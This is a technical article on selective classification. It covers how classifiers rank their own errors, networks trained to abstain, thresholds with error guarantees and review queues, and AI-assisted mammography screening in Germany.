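Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, found similar results in a larger comparison of 20 scores on five classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They used 77 altered or unusual test sets, including blurred photographs, drawings and natural images chosen for their difficulty. For the three classifiers they report in most detail, the highest softmax probability had an average AUROC between 0.83 and 0.85, while the highest logit averaged 0.79 to 0.81. Distance to the nearest training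 images fell to 0.49 on one classifier, no better than a random order.

Only Shin and Kim's own method, CANARY, reliably beat the highest probability. It uses the part of an image's representation that varies least across the training images. CANARY measures how far the image is, in that part, from correctly classified images of the predicted class, and combines this distance with the highest probability. It matched or beat the highest probability in 382 of 385 comparisons by excess AURC, but the average gain in AUROC on those three classifiers was between 0.001 and 0.009. The gains were largest where the highest probability ranked errors worst. A better score can therefore help a weak classifier, but it leaves most of the gap to a perfect ranking.

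Part of that distance is unavoidable. If a classifier is right on 80% of a thousand images that look equally blurred, no score based on the images can tell which 200 it will get wrong. Even the true s(x) would rank them all the same. Rabanser and Papernot prove an upper bound on the gap between a classifier's selective accuracy and that of a perfect order. It is the sum of five terms:

- ambiguity in the cases themselves
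- a classifier too simple for the task
- scores that put cases in the wrong order of s(x)
- chance variation in a finite test sample
- incomplete training and changes in the data

More capable networks and cleaner labels narrowed the gap in the experiments. But the bound's terms interact, so the bound cannot give the exact share of a gap due to each cause.

To check whether a confidence score could be improved, researchers can train a second, small network to predict the classifier's errors from its internal representation of each image. If the second network predicts errors no better than the classifier's own confidence does, the score has little ranking error that this network can detect. On CIFAR-10, the second network was almost no better than the classifier's confidence. On CIFAR-100 and on photographs of car models, it predicted errors clearly better than the highest probability did,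 but it added little to an ensemble.

### When a higher threshold helps

An operator who raises the confidence threshold expects selective accuracy, the classifier's accuracy on the cases it keeps, to rise. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) gives the exact condition under which selective accuracy never falls as the threshold rises. For every pair of thresholds, the cases with confidence between them must have an average accuracy no higher than that of the cases above the upper threshold. If any pair violates this condition, selective accuracy falls when the threshold moves from the lower value to the upper one.

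This follows because the accuracy above the lower threshold is a weighted average of the accuracy between the thresholds and the accuracy above the upper one. Removing the cases between the thresholds raises the average if the classifier is less accurate on them than on the rest, and lowers it if the classifier is more accurate on them.

Selective accuracy never falls as the operator removes the least confident cases if a case with higher confidence is never less likely to be right, but this condition is stricter than necessary. Suppose four equally large groups, in order of rising confidence, have accuracies of 60%, 80%, 75% and 95%. The second and third are in the wrong order, but selective accuracy rises from 77.5% to 83.3%, 85% and 95% as the operator removes one group after another. If the second group's accuracy were 90%, removing it would lower selective accuracy from 86.7% to 85%,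 the average of the two remaining groups.

The theorem covers only the cases that the classifier keeps. In the first version of the example, sending the 80% group to review raises selective accuracy from 83.3% to 85%. If the reviewer is right on only 70% of that group, the classifier and reviewer together make more errors than the classifier alone.

In Doku's medical test, a model assigned records of 10,000 hospital stays to 12 care pathways. Accuracy rose from 23% in the lowest of five confidence bands to 94% in the highest, and never fell from one band to the next. But at a threshold of 0.6, the model decided only 8% of cases, with 86% accuracy, so the good ranking saved little work.

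The condition failed in a test on film ratings, where confidence depended on the number of training ratings for a user and a film. For new users, dropping the least certain 25% of predictions cut the typical error from 1.057 to 1.012 rating points. When the model trained on early ratings and predicted later ones, dropping 10% cut the error from 1.027 to 1.021, but dropping 25% raised it to 1.035. Doku's explanation is that a count of ratings measures missing data and cannot detect a change in someone's taste. Resetting the thresholds on recent ratings did not help, because the predictions were still ranked in the wrong order. Measuring confidence by the disagreement among five models worked better, cutting the error from 1.024 to 1.001 with one small reversal.

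As Doku acknowledges, the evidence of failure comes mainly from this one dataset. The score there is also a count of ratings, which is cruder than a class probability. But class probabilities can also rank errors less well when the data change. Rabanser and Papernot found that the gap from a perfect order widened as they corrupted photographs more heavily. They also tested a cancer detector on tissue images from a different hospital, and its selective accuracy again fell short of what a perfect order would achieve.

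### Rare classes and unequal effects on groups

A high overall AUROC can hide a poor ranking of errors on a rare class. Suppose a classifier makes 60 errors on common conditions and 10 on a rare disease that it confidently calls normal. If the confidence score has an AUROC of 0.95 for the first group of errors and 0.30 for the second, the overall AUROC is the average over all 70 errors, about 0.86. Few of the missed rare-disease cases would reach a reviewer.

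In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) found this kind of problem in five image and text datasets. In each, the classifier had learned a shortcut that worked for most cases but failed for one group. For example, chest tubes are a common treatment for fluid around the lungs, so a classifier can learn to look for the tube. It then does badly on patients who have fluid but no tube, who may not have been diagnosed yet.

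Raising the confidence threshold improved average accuracy on all five datasets, but the worst group's accuracy improved less or even fell. In a test of whether one sentence follows from another, reducing coverage from 100% to 50% raised the worst group's accuracy from 65% to 75% and the next-worst group's from 77% to 95%. In a test of identifying hair colour in celebrity photographs, the worst group's accuracy fell as the threshold rose.

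To explain this, Jones and colleagues give each case a signed confidence, which is positive if the answer is right and negative if it is wrong. Raising the threshold removes cases from both sides of zero. They prove that for a broad family of symmetric distributions, including bell curves, raising the threshold increases accuracy if accuracy starts above 50% and reduces it if accuracy starts below 50%. The table shows three hypothetical groups whose signed confidences follow bell curves of equal width, with a threshold one standard deviation from zero.

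| Accuracy with no threshold | Accuracy with the threshold | Share of the group's cases answered |
|---|---|---|
| 84% | 96% | 52% |
| 60% | 68% | 33% |
| 31% | 18% | 38% |

The first two groups both improve, but the gap between them grows from 24 to 28 percentage points. In the third group, most of the answers that pass the confidence threshold are wrong.

Jones and colleagues reduced the problem with group DRO, a training method that uses group labels to minimise the loss of whichever group is doing worst. Accuracy then rose with the threshold in every group. *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, a 2026 paper, reports the opposite for a classifier of abusive comments. Group DRO broke the link between confidence and correctness there, so rejecting the least confident cases no longer removed errors at a higher rate than correct predictions. With ordinary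 training, abstention closed the error gaps for comments mentioning Muslims, women and men, but left a gap of at least 11 points for comments mentioning white people. Equalising accuracy across groups is therefore not enough unless confidence still tracks errors afterwards.

Other studies differ on how unequal the effects are. On income data, *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) found that with uncertainty-based abstention, false negative rates differed by up to 0.4 between white men and Black women. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) studied models that predict whether a pupil will answer a question correctly. When the models abstained on 20% of cases overall, the abstention rate was between 19% and 22% for every gender group. It was higher for older pupils, at 22–29% in school years 9 to 11 compared with 15–18% in years 5 to 8, probably because older pupils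 get harder questions.

Equal rates of referral do not guarantee equal accuracy, and choosing a score can involve a trade-off between the two. *The Margin Knows the Background* (2026) tested models that match images with text. On photographs of birds, differences in coverage between groups were 2.5 to 5.5 times as large with the margin as with the highest logit, but the highest logit led to more errors overall. On a second dataset, the highest logit raised the error rate in the worst-served setting by 5.4 to 6.6 percentage points.

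A classifier can also send cases from small groups to review too often. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) argues that confidence-based abstention has a disparate impact on small subgroups. Whether extra review harms them depends on how accurate the reviewer is on their cases and how the delay affects them.

### Confidence in language models

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each possible next token. For a multiple-choice question, the probability of the chosen letter works like the highest softmax probability. Longer answers are harder to score because the probability of a whole sentence shrinks with its length, and because the model splits probability among different wordings of the same answer.

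Two other methods avoid token probabilities. A user can ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage, but many cases tie if it often gives the same round number. The user can also ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree in meaning. If eight of ten answers agree, the score is 0.8. Asking ten times takes ten times as much computation as asking once, and a mistake that the model repeats every time gets a score of 1.

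Rabanser and Papernot measured token-probability confidence in two sizes of Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. They tested the models on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and MMLU, which covers many academic subjects. The last column is calculated from their figures, given that a random order has an excess AURC of −a ln a when accuracy is a.

| Model and test | Accuracy | Excess AURC | Relative AURC |
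|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, ARC-Challenge | 56.2% | 0.114 | 0.35 |
| 12B, ARC-Challenge | 68.9% | 0.091 | 0.35 |
| 4B, MMLU | 59.6% | 0.107 | 0.35 |
| 12B, MMLU | 74.5% | 0.082 | 0.37 |

Rabanser and Papernot conclude that a larger model narrows the gap from a perfect order. The relative figures, however, suggest that the larger model makes fewer errors but that its confidence separates them from right answers no better than the smaller model's does. Both models are small and date from 2025, so the figures may not apply to the much more capable models of late 2026.

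How well confidence ranked errors also varied greatly with the questions. For the smaller model, excess AURC was 0.018 on the quarter of MMLU questions that Rabanser and Papernot classed as easiest and 0.316 on the noisiest quarter. A random order has an excess of at most 0.368 at any accuracy, so confidence was at best slightly better than chance on the noisiest questions. Temperature scaling again improved calibration but not the ranking, while an ensemble of five fine-tuned copies of the model improved both.

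## Training a network to abstain

All the confidence scores described so far come from classifiers trained to answer every case. Engineers can instead train a network to classify and abstain together, so that training can focus on the cases the network will answer. Networks trained this way make fewer errors than ordinary networks at the same coverage. But most of the gain seems to come from a better classifier, because ranking the same network's answers by their highest class probability works at least as well as its learned abstention rule.

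### When low confidence is the wrong test

If a classifier can represent the true class probabilities, rejecting its least confident cases is optimal. Cortes and colleagues showed that this can fail when the classifier is restricted, for example to drawing a straight boundary between two classes.

Their example has a single measurement, and the classifier can only choose a cut-off. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 patients have values spread evenly between 0 and 10. Everyone above 6 has the disease, and nobody between 3 and 6 has it. Below 3, half the patients have it, with no pattern. The best cut-off is 6, and the classifier's confidence is the distance from it. All 150 errors are among the 300 patients below 3, who are between 3 and 6 units from the cut-off. Everyone else is within 4 units of it, so the classifier's most confident predictions are all for patients below 3, where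 it is right only half the time.

A confidence threshold would have to reject everyone between 3 and 9, about whom the classifier is always right, before it rejected any of the 300 patients below 3. If the rejection cost d is 0.2, the best confidence threshold rejects nobody, for a loss of 150. Rejecting only the patients below 3 would reduce the loss to 300 × 0.2 = 60.

Cortes and colleagues therefore learn two functions together. The sign of the predictor h(x) is the answer, and the rejector r(x) rejects the case if it is zero or negative. If the true label y is +1 or −1, the loss on a case is

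1[y h(x) ≤ 0] · 1[r(x) > 0] + d · 1[r(x) ≤ 0],

where 1[…] equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The costs are the same as in Chow's rule. Confidence-only rejection is the special case r(x) = |h(x)| − γ, with a fixed threshold γ.

This loss jumps between values, which makes it hard to minimise directly. Cortes and colleagues instead minimise an upper bound without jumps:

max{1 + ½(r(x) − y h(x)), d(1 − r(x)/(1 − 2d)), 0}.

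With d = 0.25, the best choices of h and r give a bound of 0 for a right answer, 2.5 for a wrong one and 0.625 for a rejection. These are 2.5 times the actual losses of 0, 1 and 0.25. If h and r can be any functions, minimising the bound leads to the same decisions as Chow's rule.

Cortes and colleagues compared the joint method with a leading confidence-based method on seven small public datasets. At d = 0.25, the joint method's loss was significantly lower on five of them. On the "skin" dataset, its loss was 0.043, compared with 0.158 for the confidence-based method. It rejected fewer cases there (5.2% instead of 9.3%) and made fewer errors (3.0% of all cases instead of 13.5%).

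A better rejector cannot explain all of that. Even if the joint method's classifier had been wrong on every rejected case, it would have been wrong on only 8.2% of all cases, while the confidence-based classifier was wrong on at least 13.5%. So joint training, or the wider choice of functions it allowed, also produced a better classifier.

The researchers then adjusted the confidence threshold until both methods rejected the same share of cases, and the joint method had lower error on all seven datasets. At least one of these results looks wrong. On the "australian" dataset, the confidence-based method's error reportedly rises from 8.1% to 34.9% when it rejects 17.2% of cases instead of 13.6%, but a stricter threshold on the same classifier cannot add errors.

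### SelectiveNet

Neural networks can represent far more complicated functions than a cut-off, so the example above applies to them less directly. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019), in *SelectiveNet*, give a different reason for training the abstention decision: a network that will answer only 80% of cases could devote its capacity to those cases. Similarly, a student who has to answer only five of ten exam questions can do better by revising five topics thoroughly than by revising all ten.

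SelectiveNet has four parts:

- The main body turns an image into an internal representation, which the three "heads" share.
- The prediction head computes a probability for each class.
- The selection head computes a number g(x) between 0 and 1. The network answers if it is above 0.5.
- The auxiliary head also predicts the class, but only during training.

The user chooses a target coverage κ. For a set of training images with prediction losses ℓᵢ, the prediction and selection heads minimise

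Σ g(xᵢ) ℓᵢ / Σ g(xᵢ) + λ max(0, κ − ḡ)²,

where ḡ is the average of g(xᵢ) and λ, which is 32 in the experiments, is the weight of the penalty for answering too few cases. The first term is the selective risk, with g allowed to take values between 0 and 1.

Suppose κ is 0.75 and four images have losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 2.0. If g is 1 for all four, the total is 0.60. Setting g to 0 for the last image lowers it to 0.13, with no penalty because coverage equals κ. Dropping the third image as well would lower the first term to 0.10 but add a penalty of 32 × 0.25² = 2.

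The auxiliary head has an ordinary loss over all the images, with the same weight as the selective loss. Without this loss, the network would settle on a subset of images before learning useful features, and would overfit to the wrong subset.

Coverage on new images can still miss the target. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, a network trained for 75% coverage answered 80.2% of the test images. Geifman and El-Yaniv correct this by running the trained network on a separate set of unlabeled images and changing the threshold from 0.5 to a value that makes a share κ of those images score above it. With 5,000 images, a standard bound on sampling error puts the true coverage within 1.9 percentage points of the target with 95% probability.

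The experiments compared SelectiveNet with an ordinary network that had the same main body and ranked its answers by highest softmax probability. The table gives selective risk.

| Dataset | Coverage | Ordinary network | SelectiveNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95% | 4.55% | 4.16% |
| CIFAR-10 | 80% | 1.05% | 0.86% |
| House numbers | 95% | 1.39% | 1.40% |
| House numbers | 80% | 0.61% | 0.53% |
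| Cats and dogs | 95% | 1.91% | 1.62% |
| Cats and dogs | 80% | 0.68% | 0.35% |

SelectiveNet was better in every row but one, although the absolute differences are small. In the last row, where the risk nearly halves, it made about 14 errors on 4,000 answered images instead of about 27.

Specialising in one level of coverage explains little of the improvement. Geifman and El-Yaniv trained five networks on CIFAR-10 for coverages between 70% and 90%, then set each network's threshold for all five levels. They point out that networks often did somewhat worse away from the level they were trained for, but in 24 of the 25 combinations, the selective risk was still lower than the ordinary network's at the same coverage. At 80%, the network trained for 90% had the lowest risk.

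Geifman and El-Yaniv also plotted the internal representations. The ordinary network kept rejected images of different classes fairly well separated, while SelectiveNet mixed them, perhaps because it did not use capacity to distinguish them. If so, its prediction for a rejected image would be of little use to the reviewer.

### Adding an "abstain" class

A simpler design gives the network one extra class, "abstain", and rejects a case when that class has the highest output. No training image has this label, so the loss must give the network a reason to choose it. Cao, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizing Consistent Multi-Class Classification with Rejection to be Compatible with Arbitrary Losses*, add a second term that treats every image as if it also had the label "abstain", with weight 1 − d. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers, this becomes

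−ln q_y − (1 − d) ln q_a,

where q_y is the network's output for the true class and q_a its output for "abstain".

Let pₖ be the true probability of class k. The average loss is lowest when each output is proportional to its weight in the loss, which is pₖ for class k and 1 − d for "abstain". These weights add up to 2 − d, so the ideal outputs are pₖ/(2 − d) and (1 − d)/(2 − d). "Abstain" has the largest ideal output when 1 − d is greater than every pₖ, which is Chow's rule. At d = 0.08, the ideal output for "abstain" is 0.479, which is lower than the 0.495 for a class with a probability of 0.95 but higher than the 0.443 for a class with a probability of 0.85.

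The ideal output for "abstain" is the same on every image, so the extra class adds no information to the class probabilities. With this loss, any advantage over a confidence threshold must come from how real networks fall short of the ideal. Cao and colleagues prove that the construction also works with many other classification losses, including some that do not require accurate probability estimates.

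*Self-Adaptive Training* (2020) uses an abstain class without a rejection cost. During training, it keeps a running average t of the probability that the network has given to each image's label. The loss is

−[t ln q_y + (1 − t) ln q_a].

When t is close to 1, this is nearly the ordinary loss. If an image's label is "cat" but the network has given "cat" an average probability of only 0.1, then t is 0.1 and nine tenths of the weight is on abstaining. The network learns to abstain on images whose labels it has given low probability.

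### The selection rule or the classifier

In their comparison, Geifman and El-Yaniv changed both the training and the score that decides which cases to reject. In 2022, researchers separated the two by taking networks trained to abstain, ignoring the selection head or abstain class, and ranking the answers by the ordinary class probabilities. This gave better results than the learned selection rules at every level of coverage and on every dataset they tested, with no extra computation. They concluded that these methods work well because the training produces a classifier that generalises better. They improved the results further by adding an entropy term to the training loss.

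It is less clear why training to abstain improves the classifier. It may help by giving less weight to mislabelled or hopelessly ambiguous images, as self-adaptive training does explicitly through the average t.

*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) compares this combination, which uses SelectiveNet's loss for training and the highest probability for selection, with other methods. According to the paper, one advantage of using the highest probability is that it works on networks that are already trained. Some of the other methods train a classifier on half of the data and use the other half to learn where it makes mistakes, so the random split can affect both the classifier and the selection rule.

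*Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* notes that the literature reports softmax-based scores as the state of the art. It identifies their dependence on the overall scale of the logits as a weakness and proposes two scores based on the logits themselves.

Ensembles are the main alternative to a single network's probabilities. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) says they can provide state-of-the-art uncertainty estimates. There is also a proof that, under certain assumptions, an ensemble has a lower selective risk than its individual members over a range of coverages.

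A trained selector can still help when a single network ranks its errors badly, as in two of the three tests of Rabanser and Papernot's error-predicting network. An organisation that already has a classifier should try its class probabilities first, and then an ensemble if it has enough computing power. Retraining with a method such as SelectiveNet may be worthwhile for the better classifier it produces, but that classifier's class probabilities should still be tested as the selection rule.

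### Rejection by density ratios

Soen, Husain and colleagues (2024), in *Rejection via Learning Density Ratios*, leave the classifier unchanged and start from a different question: which mix of cases would suit it best? Let P(x) be the share of case x in the real data, Q(x) its share in the ideal mix, and L(x) the classifier's expected loss on it. The ideal mix minimises

Σ Q(x) L(x) + λ Σ Q(x) ln(Q(x)/P(x)).

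The first term favours cases on which the classifier does well. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the ideal mix is from the real one. Without it, the ideal mix would contain only the easiest cases. Since the shares must add up to 1, the minimum is where L(x) + λ ln(Q(x)/P(x)) has the same value for every case. Rearranging gives the density ratio

Q(x)/P(x) = exp(−L(x)/λ)/Z,

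where Z is a constant that makes the shares add up to 1. The rule rejects a case if its ratio is at or below a threshold, meaning that the case is too rare in the ideal mix compared with the real one.

The ratio always falls as the expected loss rises, so a threshold on the ratio is also a threshold on expected loss, and at the right value it is Chow's rule. Suppose three equally common kinds of case have error probabilities of 1%, 10% and 40%, and λ is 0.5. Their ratios are 1.31, 1.09 and 0.60. A rejection cost of 0.2 corresponds to a ratio of 0.89, so Chow's rule and the ratio threshold both reject only the third kind. A different λ would change the ratios but not their order.

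To use the formula, Soen and colleagues estimate L(x) from the classifier's probabilities after temperature scaling. With the logarithmic loss they chose, the estimate is the entropy of those probabilities. In practice, their method is therefore a threshold on entropy, and their experiments are another comparison of confidence-based rejection with trained abstention.

They compared it with four trained methods on readings from gas sensors, records of human activity and images of handwritten digits. In half of the tests, they changed a quarter of the training labels. The entropy-based rule generally did as well as the trained methods or better. The trained methods became more competitive as label noise increased, and on the digits with wrong labels, the three that train a new network could do better. They were also much slower. On the digits, fitting the density ratios took about half an hour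 for all five splits of the data, while a trained method could take more than two hours for one split at one rejection cost.

*A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences*, a sequel by Alexander Soen, applies the same idea to pairs of cases and labels, then sums the shares over the labels. The new ratio is proportional to the average of exp(−loss/λ) over the possible labels, rather than to exp(−average loss/λ). The first quantity is never smaller than the second, so with corresponding thresholds the new rule keeps every case that Chow's rule would keep.

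The two versions can also rank cases differently. Suppose the loss on one case is always 0.5, while on another it is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Their expected losses are equal, so the original version ranks them equally. With λ = 0.5, the averages in the new version are 0.37 and 0.57, so it would reject the first case sooner. But if the loss just counts errors, the new ratio depends only on the chance of error, so the two versions rank all cases identically and resetting the threshold removes the difference.

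### What the training data leave out

None of these methods uses data on a reviewer. They learn from labelled cases and a rejection cost, target coverage or threshold that someone supplies. If a hospital replaced its radiologist with one who often misreads images that show a medical support device, a SelectiveNet with the same target coverage would still send the same images for review.

Some of the losses can account for a reviewer. Cao and colleagues prove that their abstain-class construction still works if the rejection cost varies from case to case. If that cost reflected a radiologist's chance of error on each image, the network would learn when to defer to that radiologist, but the hospital would need records of past readings to estimate the chance of error. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* similarly extends density ratios by comparing the classifier's ideal mix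 of cases with the reviewer's.

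## Setting the threshold in a working system

Every method described so far produces a score, but the operator still has to choose the threshold below which a case goes to review. Chow's rule gives that threshold if the rejection cost is known and the score is calibrated. Many organisations start instead from a limit on errors, a fixed amount of reviewer time, or an existing review queue.

### Guaranteeing an error rate

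Suppose a hospital wants a selective risk of at most 5%. If it takes labelled X-rays that the classifier did not train on and picks the laxest threshold at which the observed error rate is below 5%, the true rate will often be above the target, because this method favours thresholds that did well by luck in that sample.

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a procedure called selection with guaranteed risk. The user supplies N labelled cases, a target risk and a small probability δ of missing the target. The procedure sorts the cases by confidence, tries a threshold in the middle, and counts the n cases the classifier keeps and its e errors on them. It then calculates an upper bound b on the true selective risk by solving

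Σ C(n, j) bʲ (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ / ⌈log₂ N⌉, with j running from 0 to e.

The left side is the probability of seeing e errors or fewer if the true risk were b. If b is below the target, the procedure tests a looser threshold next; otherwise, it tests a stricter one. Each step halves the remaining range, so 1,000 cases take ten steps.

The table shows the first four steps for an invented sample of 1,000 X-rays, with the target and δ both set to 5%. The last column gives the bound computed without dividing δ by ten.

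| Images kept | Errors | Observed risk | Upper bound | Upper bound, δ undivided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10 | 2.0% | 4.2% | 3.4% |
| 750 | 30 | 4.0% | 6.2% | 5.4% |
| 625 | 17 | 2.7% | 4.9% | 4.1% |
| 688 | 23 | 3.3% | 5.5% | 4.7% |

The search will end with between 625 and 688 images kept. The observed risk is below 5% even with 750 kept, so the guarantee requires the hospital to do at least 62 extra reviews per 1,000 images. Dividing δ by ten accounts for the ten attempts, because if each bound fails with probability 0.5%, the chance that any of them fails is at most 5%.

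Strict targets need many labels. To get the bound below 1% with the same δ and ten steps, the classifier would have to keep 528 images with no errors.

Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the procedure on CIFAR-10 photographs with a network that misclassified 6.5% of them. With a 1% target, the network classified 78.6% of the test images and got 0.92% of those wrong. They set δ to 0.1% and report a bound of 0.99%, which looks too low. Their percentages imply about 31 errors among 3,911 kept images, for which their formula gives a bound of about 1.5%. The test result met the target, but the calculation does not guarantee the target at the stated confidence. The procedure is still in use, and *When should we trust the annotation?* applies it to a program that identifies molecules from mass spectra.

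Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, avoid dividing δ. They start with the strictest threshold, relax it step by step, and stop at the first one that fails. They can end up with a threshold that is too lax only if the first such threshold passes, which happens with probability at most δ. In the example, this method would keep 688 images if all the stricter thresholds it tried also passed.

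*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) allows more coverage by giving a weaker guarantee, which limits the selective risk only on average over all the labelled samples the operator might have drawn. Its rule accepts a threshold if the number of errors plus one is at most the target multiplied by the number of cases kept. With 30 errors in 750 kept images and a 5% target, the threshold passes because 31 is less than 37.5. However, a hospital whose sample happens to contain unusually few errors can end up with a risk well above 5%, and the guarantee doesn't limit the chance of this.

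A guarantee on average error is also harder to prove, because selective risk can rise when the threshold gets stricter. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, shows that the standard proof fails in this case, and adds an allowance for how far the chosen threshold moves in the ranking when one labelled case is removed. If the largest such move averages five places among 1,000 cases, the allowance for a 5% target is about 0.95 percentage points. SCOPE's rule has no allowance of this kind, but its average error stayed between 9.7% and 9.9% in tests with a 10% target.

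### Filling a review budget

To meet a review budget, the hospital can set the threshold from the scores of recent unlabelled images, as with SelectiveNet's coverage target. If radiologists can review 15% of images, the hospital picks the value that 15% of the scores fall below. The share sent for review then stays close to 15% as long as the images keep coming from the same population.

The share of cases that fall below a fixed threshold often changes with the mix of cases. Suppose a classifier's confidence falls below the threshold on 10% of routine X-rays and 40% of those taken at the bedside with a portable machine. If one image in six is taken at the bedside, the hospital sends 15% of all images to review. If a flu epidemic raises that share to one in three, the hospital sends 20%. At 1,000 images a day, the radiologists get 200 instead of 150, although the classifier is no worse at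 either kind of image.

The hospital could recalculate the threshold every day from the latest scores. That would bring the number of images sent to radiologists back to 150 a day, but the classifier would then decide 50 images a day that the old threshold would have referred, so its selective risk would rise. One threshold cannot keep both the workload and the error rate constant when the cases change.

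The guarantees in the previous section also assume that new cases resemble the labelled ones. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) describes a live trial of Google's mammography program on 9,266 cases at 12 British sites, in which the program's results did not affect care. The new cases differed enough from the earlier ones that the researchers had to recalibrate the threshold.

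### When the reviewers have a queue

Even when a steady 15% of cases go to review, they can arrive unevenly, and a case sent to a busy reviewer has to wait. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) work out how the threshold should account for these waits. In their setup, a language model answers one query per round and gives a confidence level. The system either accepts the answer or puts the query in a queue for human experts, who are assumed to be always right.

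The optimal rule defers a query if the model's accuracy at that confidence level is below a threshold that depends on the time left and the number of queries waiting. In the experiments, a wrong answer costs 1, a review costs 0.25 and each waiting query costs 0.03 per round. The experts finish a query in 35% of rounds, and the queue holds at most eight. With b queries already waiting, the formulas give a threshold in the last round of

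1 − 0.25 − 0.03 × (b + 0.65)/0.35.

The fraction is the number of rounds the new query can expect to wait.

| Queries already waiting | Expected wait in rounds | Cost of deferring | Accuracy below which to defer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| 7 | 21.9 | 0.91 | 0.09 |

If the model has a 60% chance of being right on a query, the system should defer when the queue is empty but accept the model's answer when three queries are waiting. In earlier rounds the thresholds are the same or lower, because a deferred query can also delay later ones. This policy is Chow's rule with a review cost c that grows with the queue. A fixed threshold would send too many cases to review when the queue is long and too few when it is short.

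Saketos and colleagues also address how to learn the model's accuracy while the system is running. The experts' answers show whether the model was right, but only on the queries the system defers. Suppose the model is right on the first three queries at some confidence level. A system that relied on this record alone would stop deferring at that level, and if the true accuracy were 60%, it would get no more expert answers to correct its estimate. Their algorithm therefore uses a cautious lower estimate of accuracy, which rises as reviews come in.

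They tested this by simulating queues for two small language models, measuring confidence by how many of 20 sampled answers agreed. On medical exam questions, agreement was a poor predictor of accuracy. Even when all 20 answers agreed, the larger model was right only 79% of the time. A rule that treated the agreement rate as the accuracy had 20 to 65 times as much avoidable cost as the best learning algorithm. On mathematics problems, where agreement predicted accuracy better, the same rule was competitive with the basic version of the algorithm.

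A hospital with an error target has a similar difficulty. To check the selective risk, it needs labels for images that the classifier decided by itself, so it has to send a sample of those to a radiologist as well.

### Two thresholds in German breast screening

In Germany's breast-screening programme, two radiologists read each woman's mammograms independently. If either finds something suspicious, they discuss the case with a senior colleague at a consensus conference, which decides whether to recall her for more tests. *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022) proposed a method called decision referral for a single reader in this process. A program gives each examination a score from 0 to 1 for how suspicious it looks. It classifies examinations that score below a lower threshold as normal and those above an upper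 threshold as suspicious, and the radiologist decides the rest.

The researchers set the thresholds using validation data from six screening sites. They chose the lower one to give the program a certain sensitivity and the upper one to give it a certain specificity. For each pair of thresholds, they combined the program's confident decisions with the radiologists' recorded decisions on the other examinations, and looked for the highest joint sensitivity without a loss of specificity. The program therefore referred examinations based only on its own score, but the thresholds applied to that score depended on how radiologists had performed as a group.

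The table gives results for 82,851 examinations from two other sites.

| Lower threshold set for | Upper threshold set for | Joint sensitivity | Joint specificity | Correctly classed as normal by the program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | – | 87.2% | 93.4% | – |
| 95% sensitivity | 99% specificity | 86.8% | 95.9% | 73.8% |
| 97% sensitivity | 98% specificity | 89.8% | 94.3% | 63.0% |
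| 99% sensitivity | 95% specificity | 93.3% | 91.0% | 44.5% |

Leibig and colleagues selected the pair in the third row. Used alone on every examination, the program was worse than the radiologist, with a sensitivity of 84.6% and a specificity of 91.3%. It improved the joint result because it was more accurate than the radiologist on the examinations where it was confident.

These results are simulated and assume that radiologists accept every confident classification. The data also include only cancers that screening had detected, so they cannot show how many the program would find among those that both readers overlooked. Vara, the company that sells the program, funded the study.

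The PRAIM study, reported in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), examined the method in practice. It covered 461,818 women screened at 12 German sites between July 2021 and February 2023, and 119 radiologists took part. Vara's program labelled the least suspicious examinations "normal" in the radiologist's worklist, but the radiologist still read them. It showed nothing at first for the most suspicious examinations. If the radiologist judged one of these unsuspicious, a "safety net" alert marked the suspicious area and prompted a second look. The radiologist could accept or reject the suggestion.

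The developers set the thresholds on earlier German screening data so that the program would label 60% of examinations normal and trigger the safety net for 1.5%. In use, the figures were 56.7% and 1.5%. The shortfall left about 15,000 more examinations without a normal label than the developers had planned for. (The program's models also changed three times during the study, so a change in the women screened may not be the reason.)

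With the program, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They recalled slightly fewer women, 37.4 per 1,000 instead of 38.3. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the program's 2,233 safety-net alerts, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. They also found 20 cancers among the 154,891 examinations in the AI group that the program had labelled normal.

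The comparison was not randomised. Radiologists chose whether to use the program's viewer for each examination, and they could see the normal label before choosing. Some read the normal examinations in that viewer and then switched to their usual software for the others. As a result, 59.4% of examinations in the AI group had a normal label, compared with 53.3% in the control group. Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this by giving more weight to examinations that were about equally likely to be in either group, given the readers and the label. Before the correction, the detection rate was 6.4 per 1,000 in the AI group and 6.0 in the control group, a difference of about 8%, so more than half of the reported increase depends on the correction. Several other statistical methods gave similar results.

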